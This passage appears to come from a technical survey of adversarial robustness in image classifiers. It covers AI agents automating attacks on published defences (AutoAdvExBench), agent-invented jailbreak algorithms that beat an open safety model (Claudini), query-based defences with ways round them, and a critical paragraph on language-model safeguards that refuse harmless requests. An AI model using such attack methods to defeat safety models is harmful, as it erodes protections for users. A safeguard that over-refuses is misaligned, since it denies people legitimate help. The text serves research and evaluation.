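Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this claim with AI agents. The benchmark contains 51 real implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the usual budget. It succeeds if the model's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

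The agents worked in four stages. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of real defences that passed each stage was:

| Stage | Defences out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Make FGSM work | 13 |
| Make PGD work | 11 |

Much of the difficulty was in ordinary programming. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version did not have. Obfuscated gradients caused trouble later on. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with one it made up, the sum of the pixels, which did not help it find adversarial examples. When PGD failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

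The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), published that July, added stronger agents:

| Agent | Real defences broken | Simplified defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

Models have improved a great deal since then, so agents would probably now score higher than 37%. A perfect score may be impossible, though, because some defences could be robust enough to keep more than half their accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, has 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, so it would narrowly count as unbroken. A successful attack also doesn't prove that the defence itself is weak, because the benchmark may run it with poor settings.

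Agents can also invent new attacks. In *Claudini*, an agent's new algorithms succeeded on up to 80% of held-out harmful requests against an open safety model, compared with at most 50% for existing algorithms. *Claudini* argues that such automated research should become the minimum test for any defence.

### When a higher cost is enough

Athalye and colleagues argue that extra computation does not count as robustness, so a model is no more robust if finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. That rule is sensible when the attacker has the weights and can compute in private. An attacker without the weights has to query the defender's system, and the defender can charge for the queries, limit them or notice them.

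Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, designed a defence for this setting. For every query, it multiplies the logits by a new random number, for example between 0.5 and 1,000. This never changes the predicted class, so clean accuracy stays the same. But an attacker who compares the scores of two images cannot tell whether a difference comes from the images or from the random numbers.

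They tested it on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, about 13/255. They also tested AAA, an older defence that reshapes the scores to lead the attacker in the wrong direction, and wrote an adaptive attack called Pendulum that reverses direction whenever it gets stuck.

| Defence | Attack | Success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Square | 100% | 115 |
| Random logit scaling | Square | 43.05% | 92 |
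| Random logit scaling | Square, averaging 25 queries at a time | 75.73% | 889 |
| AAA | Square | 45.80% | 115 |
| AAA | Pendulum with Square | 81.42% | 2,946 |

Averaging undid more than half of the drop in the success rate, but each success took almost eight times as many queries as with no defence. At a penny a query, the average cost of a success would rise from £1.15 to £8.89, enough to deter an attacker who earns £5 per success. Pendulum needed more than three times as many queries as averaging did for a similar success rate. In terms of cost, then, the results don't support Dashtbani and colleagues' claim that AAA is the weaker defence because Pendulum beats it.

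A better attack on random logit scaling may be to search on the DLR loss from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, which stays the same when the logits are rescaled. A single query would then remove the effect of the random scaling without averaging, provided that the system returns logits, as Dashtbani and colleagues assume. Their adaptive tests do not include this attack. A system that returned only rounded probabilities would reveal less, because large multipliers would turn most of them into 0 or 1.

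The defence also makes the model's confidence less trustworthy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points. This could matter in medicine, for example, where a doctor may act only on confident predictions.

Random logit scaling never changes the predicted label, so the model's true robust accuracy is the same with the defence as without it. As Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge, the defence has little effect on attacks that use only the label. These attacks typically need thousands of queries instead of dozens, but an attacker with a good substitute model can avoid the extra queries by transferring images from it, since any image that fools the unprotected model also fools the protected one.

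## Can a model resist gradient attacks without losing clean accuracy?

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network with and without it. Clean accuracy was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, a drop of 7.9 points.

The cost depends heavily on the budget. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained networks for several ℓ∞ budgets and attacked each one at the budget it was trained for:

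| Dataset | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 99.31% | – |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.36% | 95.05% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 97.37% | 89.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 92.20% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

On MNIST, a budget of 0.1 cost nothing. On CIFAR-10, even 2/255 cost more than two points, and 8/255 cost almost 13.

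Putting ordinary images back into the training batches still leaves a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. When half of each batch was unaltered, the CIFAR-10 network trained for 8/255 gained about five points of clean accuracy and lost about four under attack. Gao and colleagues proved that, in general, the network that minimises a mixture of the ordinary and worst-case losses is at least as accurate on clean images as the one from pure adversarial training, but no more robust. They also found that this trade-off need not hold on a finite training set, where many settings of the weights can share the highest robust accuracy and some may have better clean accuracy than others.

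### Data that force a choice

Tsipras and colleagues proved that for some data, no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. In their example, the label is "plus" or "minus", and each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is random, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η for "plus" and −η for "minus".

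Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. To get the highest clean accuracy, a classifier should therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can reverse the weak features. Subtracting 0.06 from each one in a "plus" example moves their average from 0.03 to −0.03, so they look exactly like those of a "minus" example. The classifier that averages the weak features is then right only 0.13% of the time. The attacker can't reverse the strong feature, because 0.06 is far too little to turn +1 into −1.

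The same attack limits every other classifier. Let b be the probability that a classifier sides with the strong feature when the weak features point the other way, and let a be the probability that it goes against both when they agree. Without an attack, the weak features always point to the correct class, so

$$\text{clean error} = 0.95\,a + 0.05\,b$$

Under attack, they always point to the wrong class. In 95% of cases the strong feature is still right, and the classifier succeeds if it sides with it. In the other 5%, both kinds of feature are misleading, and it succeeds only by going against both:

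$$\text{accuracy under attack} = 0.95\,b + 0.05\,a$$

Multiplying the clean error by 19 gives 18.05a + 0.95b, which is never less than the accuracy under attack. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19 times the clean error:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves the values in the last row. More training data cannot raise these limits, because they apply even to a defender who knows the distribution exactly.

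Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same effect in real images by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight to pixels that were barely related to the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels whose relation to the label was below a certain strength. They then trained ordinary classifiers on only the most informative pixels and found that adding weaker ones raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. With few enough pixels, ordinary training produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did. This is good evidence that the mechanism occurs in real images, but only for a linear model on an easy task.

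### Image classes are further apart than the attacker can reach

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that image classifiers do not have to choose between robustness and accuracy. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. If that distance is always more than 2ε, no altered image can be within ε of training images from two classes.

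They used four datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones. They also repeated the measurement with random labels.

| Dataset | 2ε | Smallest distance, true labels | Smallest distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
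| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0 |

The true-label figures leave out a few bad examples, such as the same photograph labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. Every dataset passes with those examples removed.

Yang and colleagues then proved that if classes are separated, a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy exists. This classifier measures the distance from the input to each class and picks the closest. On CIFAR-10, an attacked image is at most 0.031 from its own class. Since the classes are at least 0.212 apart, the image is still at least 0.181 from every other class, so the classifier labels it correctly.

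But building this classifier requires knowing every image that belongs to each class, including images outside the training set. To check that an ordinary type of network could represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues trained one on the test images. It reached 100% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 99.99% under attack. This shows that the network was large enough, but not that it could have learned to do this from the training images alone.

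Separation does not guarantee that a model can learn to classify new images. When CIFAR-10 images were given random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled images was still 0.125, about twice what the theorem requires. A perfectly robust classifier therefore exists for those random labels too, but no training method could predict the random label of a new image.

### Why both results can be true

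No dataset can meet the conditions of both theorems. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the classes overlap because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak ones can take any value. The attacker's budget is also at least as large as the distance between each weak feature's averages in the two classes. Yang and colleagues assume that the classes do not overlap and that the budget is less than half the distance between the closest points from different classes.

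Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic". That is reasonable for these benchmarks if it means that a classifier can be both robust and accurate. But Tsipras and colleagues had already allowed for such a classifier. They point out that a model trained on real data may still get part of its accuracy from features that an attacker can reverse, and will lose that part when adversarial training stops it from using them.

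The remaining problem is learning the classifier from a limited number of images, and Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest this is hard. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of training images correctly under 10-step PGD, but only 43.51% of test images. Its clean accuracy was also 16 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 6 points lower for an ordinary network.

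Theory suggests that robust accuracy can require many more training examples than clean accuracy. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies data that a linear classifier could separate perfectly even under attack. The number of examples needed for good clean accuracy on such data does not depend on the number of features, d. However, the paper proves that the robust error is at least proportional to d/n, where n is the number of examples. A small colour image has 3,072 values, so the difference could be very large, although the result covers only linear classifiers.

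### What has narrowed the gap

If the shortage of data is much of the problem, better training methods and more images should both help, and they have.

TRADES, a variant of adversarial training from 2019, separates the two goals. Write f(x) for the model's output on an image and D for a measure of how much two outputs differ. TRADES minimises

$$L(\theta,\,x,\,y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\delta\in\Delta} D\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

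The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary images. The second rewards giving the same answer to the altered image, whether or not that answer is correct, and β sets how much this counts. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255, TRADES did better than standard adversarial training on both measures:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
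| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55% | 46.63% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% |

Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorisation. With β = 6, dropout raised accuracy under attack from 48.58% to 52.32% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. On SVHN with β = 3, it raised accuracy under attack by eight points and clean accuracy by about two. But it made CIFAR-10 networks trained with standard adversarial training slightly less robust. Even the best of these CIFAR-10 networks was more than seven points less accurate on clean images than an ordinarily trained network.

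Extra images and larger networks have helped more. RobustBench lists results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, measured with AutoAttack and also with a stronger attack where someone has found one. The numbers in a network's name give its depth and width.

| Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, 2018 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
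| WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | Extra data | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16, 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first row is Mądry and colleagues' method. The two networks from 2020 give the cleanest comparison because they have the same design and come from the same paper. Extra data raised clean accuracy by almost six points and robust accuracy by almost nine. A smaller network in that paper, also with extra data, reached 89.48% clean accuracy and 62.76% robust accuracy, so size helped too, but less.

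Synthetic images come from another model trained to generate pictures like those in the training set. Their quality seems to matter as well as their number. The 2023 network used half as many as the 2021 network but did better on both measures. Its paper attributes the improvement to better diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

The last row still topped the leaderboard in April 2026. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson and colleagues. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used about 6,000 synthetic images for every real one.

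*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes the computation needed for adversarial training as an obstacle to scaling, but also points to promising results from larger models on the full ImageNet dataset.

### Mixing an accurate model with a robust one

A defender can also train two networks, one for accuracy and one for robustness, and combine their outputs. Suppose there are two classes, and the accurate model has a weight of one eighth and the robust model seven eighths. The table shows the probability each model assigns to the correct class.

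| Image | Accurate model | Robust model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.518 |
| Attacked | 0 | 0.60 | 0.525 |

The mixture is right both times, although each model is wrong once. On the ordinary image, the robust model gives the wrong class only a small lead, so the accurate model can correct it. Under attack, the robust model gives the right class a lead large enough to outweigh the accurate model's error. If that lead fell below one seventh, the mixture would be wrong even though the robust model alone would be right. Mixing therefore works best when the robust model has less confidence in its mistakes on ordinary images than in its correct answers under attack.

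On RobustBench, a mixture called MixedNUTS has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The WideResNet-70-16 from 2023, the same design as the robust half of the mixture, has 93.25% and 70.69%. Mixing therefore raised clean accuracy by about two points and lowered robust accuracy by about one.

The trade-off is better on CIFAR-100, where robust networks make many more mistakes on ordinary images. The top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. According to RobustBench's page on PyPI, a public index of Python packages, MixedNUTS reaches 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. An older mixture has 85.21% clean and 38.72% robust accuracy. Both mixtures require the defender to run two networks for every image.

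If the test attack is too weak, a defense that trades robustness for clean accuracy can appear to improve both. One leaderboard entry from 2021 added an extra block to a robust network with 92.23% clean accuracy and 66.56% robust accuracy. The new version had 93.73% clean accuracy and 71.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples transferred from the original network reduced the latter to 64.20%. The block had therefore added 1.5 points of clean accuracy and removed at least 2.36 points of robust accuracy, relative to the original's measured figures. Another entry, MeanSparse, would have led the leaderboard with 75.28% robust accuracy, but a BPDA attack lowered it to 73.10%. RobustBench invites outside researchers to submit such attacks for this reason.

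### Paying for a guarantee

Leaderboard figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and a defender who wants proof of robustness has to give up much more clean accuracy. One network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, trained to be easy to verify, has a clean accuracy of only 44.73%. At 8/255, it is provably robust on 32.24% of images and classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

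Randomised smoothing is another way to get a guarantee. The defender adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the winning class gets a share p of the votes, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, then no ℓ2 change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The worst case for the defender is a flat decision boundary that the attacker moves straight towards, and R is the distance at which the vote becomes a tie.

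For example, a share of 97.7% corresponds to two standard deviations, so σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 gives R = 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. The model therefore has to recognise images in which the typical pixel value has moved by tens of steps out of 255, and noise that strong can hide the details that distinguish similar classes.

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is much harder to cover this way, because an attacker who uses all of it can move the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. With the same share of votes, the defender would need σ = 0.87, enough noise to hide most of the picture. Keeping σ at 0.25 would require the model to be wrong on fewer than about two in a trillion noisy copies, and nobody could run enough copies to check that. At that σ, even 1,000 unanimous votes, which take 1,000 forward passes for a single prediction, prove a radius of only about 0.62 at 99.9% confidence.

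### Refusing to answer

A model can instead reject inputs that look suspicious, but it may also reject ordinary inputs by mistake, which lowers its clean accuracy. RobustBench's ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% clean accuracy. If a detector wrongly rejected more than about 1.2% of the clean images this network classifies correctly, the network would give fewer correct answers than Bartoldson and colleagues' robust network.

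False alarms matter even more when attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but also rejects 1% of ordinary inputs. In a million inputs, it stops 900 attacks and rejects 9,990 ordinary inputs, or about 11 for every attack it stops.

A reliable detector could also be turned into a robust classifier. Suppose a detector and classifier together always accept an ordinary image and never accept a wrong answer within a distance ε of it. A defender could then build a classifier that withstands any change of up to ε/2. Given an altered image, it would search all inputs within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and return that input's label. The search must succeed, because the original image is in range. Any other accepted input it finds is within ε of the original, so its label is correct too. The search could take far too long to be practical,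 but perfect detection at 16/255 would still imply that a perfectly robust classifier exists at 8/255. Claims of very high detection rates therefore need strong evidence, as Tramèr and colleagues' success against the noise-based detector showed.

Language models face a similar tradeoff when a safeguard against harmful requests also refuses harmless ones. An average refusal rate can understate how much this affects some users. If a safeguard refuses 1% of harmless requests, and all of those refusals fall on the 5% that concern medicine or computer security, then it refuses one in five harmless requests on those subjects. A safeguard's success rate against attacks is therefore hard to interpret without its refusal rate on harmless requests, including those that resemble harmful ones.

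### When is the loss close to zero?

Whether robustness costs clean accuracy depends on the data, the budget and what the defender is allowed to add. These are some of the most favourable results:

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary network, clean | Robust network, clean | Robust network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 | 99.51% | 99.59% | 98.73% |
| Restricted ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.005 | 93.47% | 92.27% | 79.90% |
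| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 94.78% | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 94.78% | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The MNIST and Restricted ImageNet results come from Yang and colleagues, who used the same network design and data for both kinds of training. The results support a claim of no loss in clean accuracy on MNIST and a loss of about one point on Restricted ImageNet, where the attacker can change each pixel value by little more than 1/255 of its range. Yang and colleagues measured robustness with only 10-step PGD. A stronger attack that targeted each wrong class in turn usually lowered robust accuracy by a further one to five points. This reduces the estimated gain in robustness but doesn't affect clean accuracy.

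The CIFAR-10 comparisons are less fair, because the robust networks are much larger than the ordinary one and were trained with synthetic images. An ordinary network with the same advantages might score higher. Tsipras and colleagues' results suggest how much size and synthetic images matter. Their CIFAR-10 network had neither advantage, and it lost almost four points of clean accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.31, smaller than the 0.5 in the table, and more than 16 points at a budget of 1.25.

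A model that loses almost no clean accuracy can still be fooled by many attacks on some tasks. At 8/255, an attacker can fool the best CIFAR-10 network in the table on at least 20% of all test images that it would otherwise classify correctly. On CIFAR-100, the most robust network on the leaderboard gets more than half of the images wrong under attack.
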